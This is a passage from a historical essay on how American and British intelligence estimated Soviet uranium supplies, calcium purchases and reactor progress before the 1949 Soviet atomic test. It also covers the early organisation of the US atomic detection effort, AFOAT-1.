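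In 1943, however, Groves had stepped in to let a Soviet order for uranium compounds go ahead under Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme. He reasoned that a refusal would hint at the American project, and he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. Oleynikov puts the quantity sold at 10 kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of oxide and nitrate, which was too little to make a difference.

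The analysts counted a shortage of pumps as a separate reason to expect delay, because it slows the later stages of production however much ore is available. A report of 17 March 1948 judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory and experimental equipment. Steury says the report relied heavily on the assumption that the controls were working, and he thinks this belief in Soviet isolation probably explains why ORE's forecasts slipped to 1953.

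The assumption was weak because the Americans knew that they had blocked certain shipments, but not whether the Soviets had gone without the equipment or made it themselves. Lowenhaupt, whose section had pressed for the controls, could not say how much they had slowed the Soviet programme, "if at all". He was certain only that the controls had forced factories in the Soviet bloc to make a wider range of goods.

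### From tons of oxide to a number of bombs

To turn an ore estimate into a limit on bombs takes one line of arithmetic:

N = (S × 0.85 × r × y) ÷ m

N is the number of bombs, and S is the stock of uranium oxide in tons. The factor 0.85 is uranium's share of the oxide's weight, and r is the fraction of that uranium that reaches a reactor as usable metal. Each ton of metal yields y kilograms of plutonium, and each bomb contains m kilograms.

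In June 1947 the analysts credited the Soviets with 514 tons of oxide already available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. Two years later the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee had much larger figures for the stock. Arneson's State Department note gives it as 1,325 tons of oxide most probably and 2,150 at most. By then American and British intelligence were working out the figures for mining and accumulated ore together. They put annual production at 570 to 850 tons:

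| Source of uranium oxide | Tons a year, July 1949 |
|---|---|
| Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany | 250–400 |
| Czechoslovakia | 200–250 |
| Poland and Bulgaria | Small quantities |
| The Soviet Union itself | About 100–150 |

The last row is the total minus foreign supplies. The committee thus believed that more than four-fifths of the uranium came from outside the Soviet Union, which made prewar surveys of Soviet territory a poor guide to Soviet supply. It expected the Saxon deposits to run out in about a year and the Czechoslovak mines between 1955 and 1957. By these estimates, the Soviets would have accumulated about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957.

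The most probable stock, 1,325 tons of oxide, contains about 1,126 tons of uranium. Allowing about a quarter for refining losses and material still being processed leaves 850 tons of metal. The maximum stock contains 1,828 tons of uranium, and a slightly larger allowance leaves 1,320. Deductions of this size also fit the committee's total for 1957. If the Saxon mines produce for one more year and the other mines for seven or eight, all at the lower rates, the total rises from 850 tons to between 2,450 and 2,650.

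The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium each ton contains, but more of that plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. This isotope releases neutrons spontaneously and can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early, which weakens the explosion. The Americans had just recalculated the risks and begun leaving their fuel in longer. The committee assumed that the Soviets, being short of uranium, would be even more willing to do so and would get twice as much plutonium per ton as the Americans had been getting. Arneson warned that if they did not, their maximum stockpile could be as little as half the estimate.

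Taking 200 grams a ton for the old rate and 400 for the doubled one, 850 tons of metal yields 170 to 340 kilograms of plutonium. At about 6 kilograms a bomb, that is enough for 28 to 57 bombs. (Kurchatov's draft decree for the 1949 test puts the charge of RDS-1 at 6.4 kilograms, rather more than Shamberg's round figure of 5.) The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Estimate | Usable metal (tons) | Bombs at 200 g a ton | Bombs at 400 g a ton |
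|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, June 1947 | About 330 | 11 | 22 |
| Most probable stock, July 1949 | 850 | 28 | 57 |
| Maximum stock, July 1949 | 1,320 | 44 | 88 |
| Total supply by 1957 | 2,500 | 83 | 167 |

For July 1949, the maximum stock at the higher yield gives three times as many bombs as the probable stock at the lower yield. Even the smallest figure in the table, for the June 1947 stock, is well above one bomb.

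The ceilings in the CIA memorandum of July 1948 were lower, at 20 bombs by 1955 if the first bomb came in mid-1953 and 50 if it came in mid-1950. Ore alone cannot explain the difference, because the Soviets would have mined the same amount of uranium by 1955 in either case. Both ceilings fit a steady rate of ten bombs a year from the first bomb until mid-1955, so they seem to have been based on a production rate and the number of years it would run. At 200 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium, ten bombs a year would use 300 tons of uranium metal annually.

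The same memorandum shows that the CIA was by then using the ore figure to estimate how many bombs the Soviets could build. After consulting geologists, reading more of the literature and receiving some field reports, its analysts decided they had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. They raised their estimate of the number of bombs "as a result", but did not cite the extra uranium as a reason to change the dates.

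### How much uranium the first bomb needed

A charge of 6 kilograms requires 15 tons of irradiated uranium at the higher yield and 30 tons at the lower one. The first Soviet production reactor yielded less than either. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, gives the same early yield as Shamberg, 100 grams a ton, so the 6.4 kilograms in RDS-1 took about 64 tons. That is still a small fraction of the hundreds of tons the analysts credited the Soviets with.

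Filling the reactor takes more uranium, because a reactor that runs on natural uranium produces no plutonium until it holds enough fuel to sustain a chain reaction. The Soviets therefore had to load all of that fuel before they could make their first gram. Diakov gives the load as 120 to 130 tons, and Oleynikov gives 150. At the early yield, one load would contain 12 to 15 kilograms of plutonium, enough for two bombs. Including the about 45 tons in the research reactor F-1, the first bomb required just under 200 tons of uranium metal.

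In June 1947 the analysts had allowed the Soviets more than that, so by their own figures a shortage of ore would not have prevented a first bomb. The 514 tons of oxide would have made about 330 tons of metal, enough to fill both reactors with at least 130 tons left over.

Soviet orders for calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, but the analysts objected that a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves". By Diakov's figures, a 100-megawatt reactor made about 0.1 kilograms of plutonium a day, so 500 megawatts would make roughly 180 kilograms a year. At 200 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium, that would use some 900 tons of uranium a year. The stock and reserves of June 1947 came to about 2,640 tons of uranium, which would have lasted just under three years.

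An engineer might reasonably refuse to build a plant that would run out of fuel so soon, but in those three years the reactors could have made enough plutonium for nearly 90 bombs. The ore figure was evidence that such reactors would have short lives. The analysts took it, along with reports that the programme was going badly, as evidence that the Soviets had at most a very small pilot reactor. A shortage of ore did not prevent a first bomb, but it could delay the forecast date by pushing back the assumed start of Soviet reactor work. Lowenhaupt, who had worked on the calcium evidence, later called the reasoning "hubris". Nobody had considered that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information and more uranium than the Americans supposed.

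The analysts' best defence is that a lack of uranium did hold up the Soviet programme at the start. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed that the uranium captured in Germany had saved a year. By that estimate, the test would have come in about August 1950 without it, close to the analysts' earliest possible date. A shortage that severe could justify a forecast of mid-1950, but only a much worse one could justify mid-1953.

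The British also based their forecast mainly on limited uranium, but their date, January 1951, was two and a half years earlier than the one US analysts considered most probable. Since both groups assumed that uranium was scarce and still reached such different dates, the later date must have depended on something besides ore.

Uranium scarcity was a better reason to expect a small stockpile than a late first bomb. Each additional bomb needs more irradiated uranium, so a country that has exhausted its mines has to stop. Stalin had no bombs, and the first few would end the American monopoly, so he had reason to pursue them even though a government might put less effort into a programme that could never make many. By July 1949 Arneson was treating heavy water, rather than uranium, as the possible limit on timing.

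### Where the Soviets got their uranium

In May 1945 the Soviet Union was severely short of uranium. Kurchatov reported that his laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide available. According to Mellor, the secret police counted only 430 tons of ore that spring. Uranium from Germany eased the shortage within weeks.

Oleynikov tells how two physicists, Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went looking for German uranium on their own initiative. A bookkeeper at a plant in the Grünau district of Berlin directed them to a building where people had experimented with uranium. The plant's records showed that a company had shipped several hundred tons, but not where to. In Potsdam the physicists learned the name of the head of the company's Belgian office and had Soviet military counter-intelligence arrest him. After a night of interrogation he named Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns with that name, ten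 of them in the Soviet zone, and the physicists found nothing in the first nine. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they walked through a tannery's warehouse and saw only barrels of lead, used to tan hides. The chief engineer mentioned that another firm had left some barrels next to the lead. Those barrels held uranium oxide, and the Soviets sent more than 100 tons of it to Moscow.

Another Soviet group found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure oxide at a heavily bombed plant in Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which American aircraft had attacked. In 1946 Kurchatov put the total haul at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds, which would have contained about 255 tons of uranium if it had all been oxide. Oleynikov concludes that this was enough to run both F-1 and the production reactor at first. The Soviets therefore had most of the material for their first bomb by the autumn of 1945, none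 of it from Soviet mines.

The next source was Jáchymov, the Czechoslovak mining town whose ore the Curies had used in their experiments. The Red Army occupied its mines in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves wrote his letter about the 97 per cent, Czechoslovakia signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of its uranium. Zeman writes that the treaty resembled, in its main points, the agreement Britain and the United States had made with Belgium in September 1944. In 1948, German prisoners of war made up nearly half the workforce of 7,966.

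The West knew about Jáchymov fairly early. The British consul in Karlovy Vary visited in January 1946 and reported that the mines were in Russian hands. In February a French diplomat told a British colleague that Stalin had asked for the mines' entire output. Washington knew of the treaty by early 1947. Over those two years, reports reached London and Washington that mining was growing fast and all the ore was going to the Soviet Union. This information probably helps explain why the July 1949 figures for Czechoslovakia were so specific.

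The Soviets were lucky in Saxony, across the border. Zeman notes that in August 1945 nobody yet knew the hills there held the richest uranium deposits in Europe, and Groves's survey four months later did not mention them. The July 1949 committee knew that Saxony was the largest source, but it expected the Soviets to finish "cleaning out" the deposits in about a year. If that had been right, the Soviets would have lost nearly half of their annual supply by mid-1950.

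Soviet territory supplied the rest. Steury says that Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which he defines as containing 50 per cent or more. He is broadly right about the contrast, but the rich ore was in the Congo. American ore typically contained less than 1 per cent uranium, and Canadian ore could reach about 30 per cent oxide. Groves listed American deposits, along with the Soviet ones, among those that nobody would work unless cost did not matter.

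Steury's figure of 1 to 2 per cent is too high for most Soviet ore. Mellor gives a range of 0.14 to 4.52 per cent oxide at Tiuia-Muiun, but that mine had closed in 1936. Shamberg states that a ton of uranium took thousands of tons of ore, which implies a recovered yield of 0.1 per cent or less. Steury also says that the deposits the Soviets were working by 1946 were in the Urals. The plutonium works were in the Urals, but Mellor puts almost all the uranium deposits known in 1940 in and around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, where the combine that mined them was also located.

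Uranium can be extracted from poor ore, but doing so is expensive. If each ton of uranium required two or three thousand tons of ore, the Central Asian combine's 176,600 tons of ore in 1947 would yield 60 to 90 tons of uranium, about half the load of the first production reactor. Groves said such deposits could be used only if a government completely disregarded costs. The Soviet secret police had taken over the mines in 1944 and worked them with prisoners from the labour camps. Steury reports that on 24 August 1949 the CIA recognised that the Soviets were developing ways to exploit low-grade ore but found it "impossible to estimate on what scale".

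The scale soon made the stockpile ceilings obsolete as well. By Diakov's figures, the first production reactor made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948 and 19 in 1949. Kurchatov then proposed leaving the fuel in the reactor longer, as the American committee had guessed he might. From 1950 to 1954 the reactor discharged about 340 tons of uranium a year containing about 58 kilograms of plutonium, or about 170 grams a ton. By the end of 1954 this one reactor had produced enough plutonium for more than 50 bombs, although the Soviets did not necessarily build that many.

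It had also used about 1,700 tons of uranium in those five years, two-thirds of the 2,500 tons that the July 1949 committee had expected to last the whole Soviet programme until 1957. Three larger graphite reactors started up at the same site between April 1950 and September 1952. Each made about 260 grams of plutonium a day in its first year at full power. At 170 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium, the four reactors together would have needed around 2,000 tons of uranium a year, enough to use up the committee's 2,500 tons in about fifteen months, though some of the uranium may have been metal recovered from earlier loads.

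## Evidence from calcium, shipments and letters

While American analysts were using geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviets could have, reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, suggested a good deal more. In December 1946 an engineer from the works told the Americans in Berlin that it had recently begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Every afternoon trucks took the calcium to Berlin in boxes labelled for Zaporozhe, a town on the Dnieper. He believed it was a "slowing agent" (a moderator) used in making atomic explosive.

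He was wrong about that, but Lowenhaupt recalls that his section had been waiting for such a lead. Its staff had read reports on the Auer company's plant at Oranienburg, which had used calcium to make uranium metal for Germany's wartime reactor experiments. They also knew that Auer's chief scientist, Nikolaus Riehl, had gone to the Soviet Union with his research team in 1945. If Riehl was making uranium there by his old method, he would need calcium.

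Historians rely on Lowenhaupt for nearly all of this story, which he told in two articles in the CIA's internal journal in 1967 and 1973. Steury notes that the source material for the articles is not available.

### Why the calcium pointed to uranium

Uranium leaves the mill combined with oxygen, which chemists may then replace with fluorine. To get metal, a factory has to remove whichever element is present. Calcium can do this because it binds both more strongly than uranium does. But impurities in the calcium can pass into the uranium, and some of them, especially boron, absorb so many neutrons that even minute amounts can stop a reactor.

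The section put the question to Frank Spedding, an expert on uranium metal at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa. He said that American factories normally used magnesium because it was cheaper, but that calcium would also give excellent metal if the factory started from uranium fluoride and used distilled calcium. Distilling calcium means boiling it and condensing the vapor, which leaves many impurities behind.

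By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the engineer's report and added to it. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, twice the rate he had described, and they wanted it distilled.

The analysts then looked for a non-nuclear use for the calcium. Former Bitterfeld engineers told them that during the war the plant had made about 5 tons a month of 95 per cent pure calcium, which Osram and Philips used to remove traces of gas from radio valves. It had also made about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings, and the German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. Thirty tons a month was therefore a plausible quantity for Bitterfeld, but German industry had never needed that much calcium at such purity.

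The two American firms that made calcium produced only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. Steury gives this figure as total American production, but the total must have been higher, because one of the firms, Union Carbide, sold most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission. The British also surveyed non-atomic uses in Britain and on the Continent to rule out a non-atomic explanation for the calcium.

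The Soviet specification was the best evidence of what the calcium was for. It called for less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, both strong absorbers of neutrons. A maker of bearings or radio valves would have had no reason to pay for such purity. In mid-1947 a former Bitterfeld engineer sold his research papers to American army intelligence in Berlin and handed over samples of the calcium. Spedding analysed the samples and by late that year had found the distilled calcium quite adequate by American atomic standards.

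### From Bitterfeld to Elektrostal

The analysts still had to find out where the calcium went. The cargo sent to Zaporozhe turned out to be cells from a magnesium plant, not calcium. Other reports mentioned air shipments to Leningrad, or Soviet calcium works planned for Magnitogorsk, Kiev or Dzerzhinsk. The analysts finally identified the destination from a combination of letters, a returning scientist and two freight records.

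Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that American and British intelligence came across the German scientists' letters home by chance around early 1946. In a letter of 18 March, the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz gave his son the name and Berlin address of the Soviet officer who acted as go-between. Soviet censors later cut the letters heavily, and every letter carried the same return address, Post Box 1037P, Moscow. But a letter that Riehl sent in October 1946 bore the postmark of Elektrostal, a steel town about 60 kilometres east of Moscow.

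Lowenhaupt's articles give different accounts of Frau Blobel, Riehl's secretary. In the later one, she is his former secretary and told an agent about the postmark. In the earlier one, she writes from the Soviet Union in March 1947, and her letter confirms that the Auer group was living 60 kilometres from Moscow. Both accounts point to Elektrostal as the group's location.

The returning scientist was Adolf Krebs. The Soviets had flown him to Moscow without his consent for a job interview and taken him to Elektrostal to meet Riehl. When he declined the job, they let him return to East Germany, and he fled to the West, fearing reprisals. He reported that Riehl was "segregating uranium on a production scale" with electric furnaces. Three other German atomic scientists defected after interviews in the Soviet Union. After that, the Soviets told no East German anything about the Germans working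 there.

After Krebs's report, the analysts searched their files again and found a British report that uranium ore was travelling from Jáchymov to Elektrostal. One of Lowenhaupt's articles mentions three carloads, and the other mentions a ten-ton car every ten days, or three a month. A plant using all the calcium on order would have needed much more ore from elsewhere, because even if the cars had carried pure uranium oxide, their 30 tons a month would have contained only about 25 tons of uranium.

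The second freight record came from a CIA source at Bitterfeld who had access to the firm's papers. It showed that three rail cars of calcium left on 26 July 1947 for "Elektrostahl Moskau", Post Box 3. Research laboratories do not take calcium and ore by the carload, so Elektrostal had to have a factory. Lowenhaupt adds that the analysts had to conclude from the record that the Soviets were at least trying to build a large plutonium reactor.

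The factory was already operating by then. Oleynikov writes that Soviet aircraft had carried calcium from Bitterfeld since November 1945, more than a year before the engineer came forward. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957), based on interviews with scientists who had since returned, says that Elektrostal was making a ton of pure uranium a month by mid-1946. The Americans had documentary proof of the factory about a year later.

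From 1947 British intelligence had an agent inside the Bitterfeld works who supplied monthly box-by-box shipping figures, chemical analyses and new Soviet specifications. Lowenhaupt thought that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation as the Soviets did.

British and American intelligence had enough access to the Bitterfeld calcium plant to plan sabotage. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, suggested secretly adding boron to the calcium to ruin the uranium made with it. The plant's routine tests might have detected ordinary boron, so an American colleague, Charles Campbell, proposed boron enriched in boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, because a much smaller amount would do. The Atomic Energy Commission lent the material without paperwork. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year,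 and the agent, afraid of being caught, refused to put the larger dose needed into the undistilled metal. After the Soviet test the boron went back into storage in the United States.

### How much uranium the calcium could make

Freeing one uranium atom takes two calcium atoms, but a uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom. A perfect reaction would therefore yield almost three tons of uranium per ton of calcium. Real factories use extra calcium and lose some of the uranium. Early in 1948 Union Carbide's engineers went through the Bitterfeld data and helped the analysts allow for both effects. The estimates Lowenhaupt reports work out to 2 to 2.2 tons of uranium per ton of calcium.

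At the lower ratio, 30 tons of calcium a month would make 60 tons of uranium, or 720 tons a year. American analysts estimated that two 250-megawatt reactors like those at Hanford would need a first loading of 200 tons of uranium and then use about 500 tons a year. The total for the first year would be about 700 tons, close to what the calcium could make. This may be how they arrived at two reactors totaling 500 megawatts in their summary report of 1 June 1947.

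The ore supply estimated in the same report could not have sustained such a rate. The analysts thought the Soviets had 514 tons of oxide, which contained about 437 tons of uranium and would have lasted just over seven months. They gave more weight to the ore figures, judged the reserves too small for such a project, and added that the "best information indicates that this program is not proceeding well". They therefore concluded that the Soviets had at most a very small pilot reactor.

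By mid-1949 the analysts had more data, but the calcium still pointed to more uranium than the ore estimate allowed:

| Basis of the estimate, mid-1949 | Uranium metal (tons) |
|---|---|
| Calcium stockpile of 680 tons | About 1,500 |
| Ore, most probable | 850 |
| Ore, maximum | 1,320 |

The calcium figure was 76 per cent above the most probable ore figure and 14 per cent above the maximum ore figure. The estimators again favoured the ore figure and assumed one 250-megawatt graphite reactor, half of what the calcium figure implied, with a heavy-water reactor as the alternative.

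The June 1947 report shows that ORE's analysts considered the clandestine reports on calcium and overruled them, although Burr writes that ORE failed to consider them.

Taking the lower figure made sense only if the ore estimate was sound. A factory cannot make more uranium than its ore contains, however much calcium it has, but the calcium purchases were a reason to doubt the estimate. The Soviets knew how much ore they had, and they were unlikely to keep buying calcium for 1,500 tons of uranium if they expected to have 850. They could have been building up a reserve, or buying ahead of mines they hoped to open. Even so, the analysts could have raised their ore estimate part of the way, and they did not.

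The calcium figure also had weaknesses. By the end of 1947 Bitterfeld had made about 337 tons of calcium, an average of 16 tons a month since April 1946, not 30. It had distilled only 112 tons, and stopped distilling in July 1948. The 680 tons that Lowenhaupt calls distilled calcium must therefore include a good deal of crude metal that the analysts expected the Soviets to distil at home.

The analysts also could not be sure that Bitterfeld was the only supplier. Union Carbide had a translation of a 1938 Soviet paper on founding a calcium industry, but the war had almost certainly interrupted any such plans, so the analysts concluded that the Soviets had no sizeable industry of their own. They were nearly right. According to Oleynikov, an experimental shop at Elektrostal made its first calcium in November 1946, but the Soviets needed German imports until a large plant opened in 1950. Lowenhaupt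 admits that the analysts also spent too much effort on whether the Soviets would switch to magnesium, as the Americans had. Such a switch would have made the calcium count too low.

The first production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, less than either figure implied. The calcium was a misleading measure of what the Soviets had in 1949, but a better guide to what they were building towards. Lowenhaupt puts their total reactor power at perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. He thought everybody had missed the best clue to this expansion. The Soviets had asked Bitterfeld to design a calcium works to be built in the Soviet Union, and the plans for the plant that would supply its raw material noted "the possibility of being doubled". Doubling the works would have given them enough calcium for 100 to 120 tons of uranium a month.

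### The purity specification of February 1947

The calcium orders also held a clue to the date of the first Soviet reactor, which was the weakest part of the American forecast. In April 1946 the Soviets told Bitterfeld to raise output to 30 tons a month, at roughly ordinary purity. In October they decided to build a large distillation plant there. In November they sent purity limits based only on each impurity's theoretical neutron absorption. In February 1947 they replaced these with much more realistic limits, and in March they ordered the plans for calcium works in the Soviet Union.

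Between November and February the Soviets had evidently learned how much impurity they could tolerate. Lowenhaupt later concluded that they had learned this from the research reactor F-1, which had started on 25 December 1946. With a working reactor, physicists no longer have to rely on theory to judge how pure their materials must be.

At the time, he and his colleagues thought instead that the Soviets had taken measurements in an exponential pile, a mock-up about a tenth of the size of a reactor. It is too small to sustain a chain reaction, but physicists can put a neutron source in it, take the source out and measure how quickly the reaction dies away. A country at that stage has not yet built its first reactor, so the analysts went on believing that the Soviets had started theirs in mid- to late 1947. Lowenhaupt writes that this belief was crucial to their earliest possible date.

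Analysts could have guessed that a Soviet reactor started between the dates of the two specifications. Adding the 31 months that the United States took from its first reactor to its first test, they would have forecast a Soviet test between June and September 1949, a range that includes the actual test at the end of August.

Nobody could have been sure of this in 1947. An exponential pile would also have produced useful measurements, and a customer sometimes relaxes a specification because the supplier cannot meet it. Lowenhaupt made the connection in hindsight, citing a 1967 Soviet book for F-1's starting date. But an estimate of the earliest possible date should have allowed for a reactor that was already running, which fitted the evidence at least as well as a mock-up did and would have put that date in 1949.

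### Graphite or heavy water

The purity of the calcium was also relevant to which type of reactor the Soviets were building. Heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than graphite, so a heavy-water reactor has more neutrons to spare and can run on less pure uranium. Uranium pure enough for a graphite reactor will work in either type, but uranium made to the looser standard would have stopped a graphite reactor "in its tracks", as Lowenhaupt puts it.

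The final Soviet specification met the stricter standard, and so did the samples from Bitterfeld. Looking back, Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody had concluded that the first Soviet reactor must use graphite. He supposed they had thought the Soviets might follow American practice. Once the Americans could make very pure uranium, they used it in their heavy-water research reactor at Chicago as well as in the graphite reactors at Hanford.

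His "must" is too strong, because pure uranium does not rule out heavy water, though it does make graphite more likely. Bitterfeld had trouble getting the vacuum pumps and special steel needed for distillation, and a country that planned to use only heavy water would have had little reason to insist on distillation.

The analysts had far more direct evidence of heavy water. Krebs told them that Max Vollmer, a German physical chemist, was working on ways to produce it. This surprised them because they already knew that another group of Germans, from the Leuna chemical works, was working on heavy water at a Moscow institute. By July 1949 they also had the definite proof that Arneson reported in his State Department note, but they had still heard no rumour of reactor-grade graphite.

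This contrast came partly from the analysts' sources. Many of the best were Germans or people who dealt with them, and the Soviets had put Germans to work on heavy water but given them no direct part in the plutonium reactors. An analyst who followed the Germans would therefore hear about heavy water whether or not it mattered to the first bomb. Other travellers' reports also led to heavy water. In the weeks after the test, people returning from the Soviet Union described a heavily guarded plant at Chirchik, near Tashkent, that was rumoured to be an atomic energy plant. According to the Wilson Center, it made heavy water.

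Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that the project would use graphite because it was quicker. Vollmer's group designed a heavy-water plant for Norilsk, in the far north, but it did not start up until 1952. Impure ammonia in the plant foamed so badly that it blocked the equipment, and the Soviets ordered the plant shut in 1962.

A heavy-water reactor alone could not have given the Soviets a bomb before mid-1951, so the committee's earliest date of mid-1950 made sense only if the Soviets had a graphite reactor. Yet the estimators rated graphite no higher than heavy water, even though the calcium evidence gave them reason to favor graphite. This may have helped keep their most probable date late, though the estimate does not show how much weight they gave each type of reactor.

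### What the German scientists did not know

Well over a hundred technicians had gone to the Soviet Union in groups led by a few prominent German scientists. The analysts used the letters and Krebs's report to work out what most of these groups were doing and where. The last column of the table draws on Oleynikov and on what the scientists said when they returned.

| Leader | Work | Where the analysts placed the group in 1947 | Where it was |
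|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaus Riehl | Uranium metal | Elektrostal | Elektrostal |
| Gustav Hertz | Isotope separation | Near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea | Near Sukhumi |
| Manfred von Ardenne and Peter Adolf Thiessen | Isotope separation | Near Sukhumi | Near Sukhumi |
| Max Vollmer | Heavy water | Near Sukhumi | Moscow, from 1946 |
| Heinz Pose | Reactor research | East of the Urals | Obninsk, south-west of Moscow |
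| Hans Born | Biological effects of radiation | Near Elektrostal | Elektrostal, then the Urals from December 1947 |

None of these groups built the plutonium reactor or designed the bomb. The CIA concluded in 1957 that Riehl's team had probably brought forward Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. It also found that the Germans had apparently contributed nothing directly to plutonium production or weapons, because the Soviets had kept them away from the production plants. Even if analysts had read all their mail and understood it correctly, they would not have learned when the reactor started or how far the weapon designers had got.

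Analysts could not date the reactor from the calcium shipments either. Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium on 1 July 1948, nine days after the production reactor in the Urals reached full power, and started again in August 1949, the month of the test. The analysts thought the Soviets had opened their own distillation plant. Someone who knew about the reactor might suspect a connection, because the Soviets would have needed less new uranium while the reactor still held its first full load. Lowenhaupt still believed the distillation plant explanation in 1973, though he accepted that the reactor's needs had probably played a part.

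Finding the reactor took even longer. In 1951 British analysts located Born's group from letters in which the censors had left little besides the weather. For each of about a dozen days, they compared the weather described in the letters with charts of the whole Soviet Union and marked the areas that matched. Only one stretch of the Urals, north and south of Sverdlovsk, matched on all of those days.

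A letter from a man named Rintelen then narrowed the search. On his way to join the group he had spent a day in a city with an underground railway, which had to be Moscow. He had taken a train to a large town, stayed the night, then travelled five more hours by train and two by bus. The analysts checked the timetables and found one train that fitted, an afternoon service from Sverdlovsk to Kyshtym. The plutonium reactor, which had by then been running for about three years, was in the same district.

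Other clues also became useful too late to help the forecast. Lieutenant Colonel Sidenko, the go-between in Hertz's letter of March 1946, arrived in New York that December to work for Amtorg. His group bought about three million dollars' worth of goods that seemed to be for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. The analysts misspelled his name until a Soviet defector corrected it in 1950.

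Meanwhile, the British and Americans prepared Operation Dragon, an effort to question the scientists when they came home. Most did not return until 1954 or 1955, according to Burr's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (2018). The Soviets had first given them several years of routine work so that their knowledge would go out of date. Riehl defected when he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize, and he and others described the Elektrostal processes in full.

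Lowenhaupt writes that the early findings from tracking the Germans encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet explosion two years before anyone expected one.

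## Building a system to detect a distant nuclear test

The idea of watching for a Soviet test predated the evidence from Bitterfeld. In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who ran the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, wrote to Groves proposing a continuous watch on the atmosphere for signs of foreign atomic explosions. He asked which instruments would be suitable and requested the data from Operation Crossroads, the American tests at Bikini Atoll that summer. Groves replied at the end of December that detection was practicable, but that the instruments and procedures needed development and the system would need a fast communications network. Northrup, who had been AFOAT-1's technical director, and Rock describe the exchange in a 1966 history of the programme in the CIA's internal journal.

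During Crossroads, B-29s had sampled the air and other teams had listened for the explosions at long range, but the results were unclear. Better evidence had come by accident after the first American test, in New Mexico in July 1945, when Eastman Kodak found stray spots on batches of film. In *To Catch a Bug*, Gordin (2009) traces the spots to the film's strawboard packaging, which was radioactive because its makers had used water from rivers in the Midwest. Debris from the test had evidently travelled that far and was still radioactive enough to mark film.

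### Lewis Strauss and the two-year estimate

Lewis Strauss, a Wall Street financier who had worked for the Navy during the war, joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947. In an April memorandum he wrote that "continuous monitoring of the radioactivity in the upper atmosphere" might be the only way to discover another country's test. By Northrup and Rock's dates, Vandenberg had already asked the services and the Commission on 14 March to form a committee of specialists. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* therefore gives Strauss too much credit when it says his memorandum set the Central Intelligence Group to work. Strauss did get the armed services to act, and he later found some money.

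On 30 June Hillenkoetter, Vandenberg's successor, reported that a complete system would take two years. He recommended sampling the air at once, mainly to learn how radioactive it normally was. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, replied that two years was unacceptable. Strauss went to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who assumed that somebody was already watching for Soviet tests. Strauss told him that the Commission would do it if the services would not. The Commission would then have to ask Congress for aircraft, and Congress would learn that nobody had been watching.

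Forrestal passed the matter to General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff. On 16 September 1947 Eisenhower made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, including collecting and analyzing the scientific data. His directive provided no money and set no priority. Two days later the Air Force became a separate service, and its Special Weapons Group began planning detection trials with the Commission.

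The Americans had good reasons to start early, although the official forecasts did not indicate that a Soviet test was close. The equipment would take years to develop, and nobody could recognise unusual radioactivity without a record of normal levels. The Americans could also try out their methods only during their own nuclear tests, and the next series was due in spring 1948.

Hillenkoetter's two-year timeline was also consistent with the forecasts of the time. In June 1947 ORE estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest, so a system finished in mid-1949 would have been ready about six months before then. The Air Force's interim network was operating routinely by April 1949, 22 months after Hillenkoetter's report.

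In December 1947 the CIA wrote that a Soviet bomb before 1953 was doubtful, which made work on a detection system look less urgent. One director of intelligence objected that such an optimistic finding would make readers complacent and give them no "incentive to action".

### When AFOAT-1 began, and what its name meant

Historians disagree about when AFOAT-1 was founded. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, give December 1947, and Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, gives August 1948. In his later collection, Burr writes that the Air Force created the office in late 1947 and that it became known as AFOAT-1 only afterwards. Northrup and Rock describe it as newly organised when it began interim surveillance in August 1948. The Air Force therefore probably set up a detection office in December 1947, used it to run the spring trials,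 and reorganised it as AFOAT-1 by August 1948.

Friedman and his co-authors, who worked for the Navy, expand the name AFOAT-1 as "Air Force Office of Atomic Tests". A 1952 letter from the office, bound into the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV*, gives "Office for Atomic Energy" and places it under the Deputy Chief of Staff for Operations. A September 1949 report adds "Section 1". The letters therefore probably stand for Air Force (AF), Operations (O) and atomic energy (AT).

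### Why experts doubted that debris could be caught

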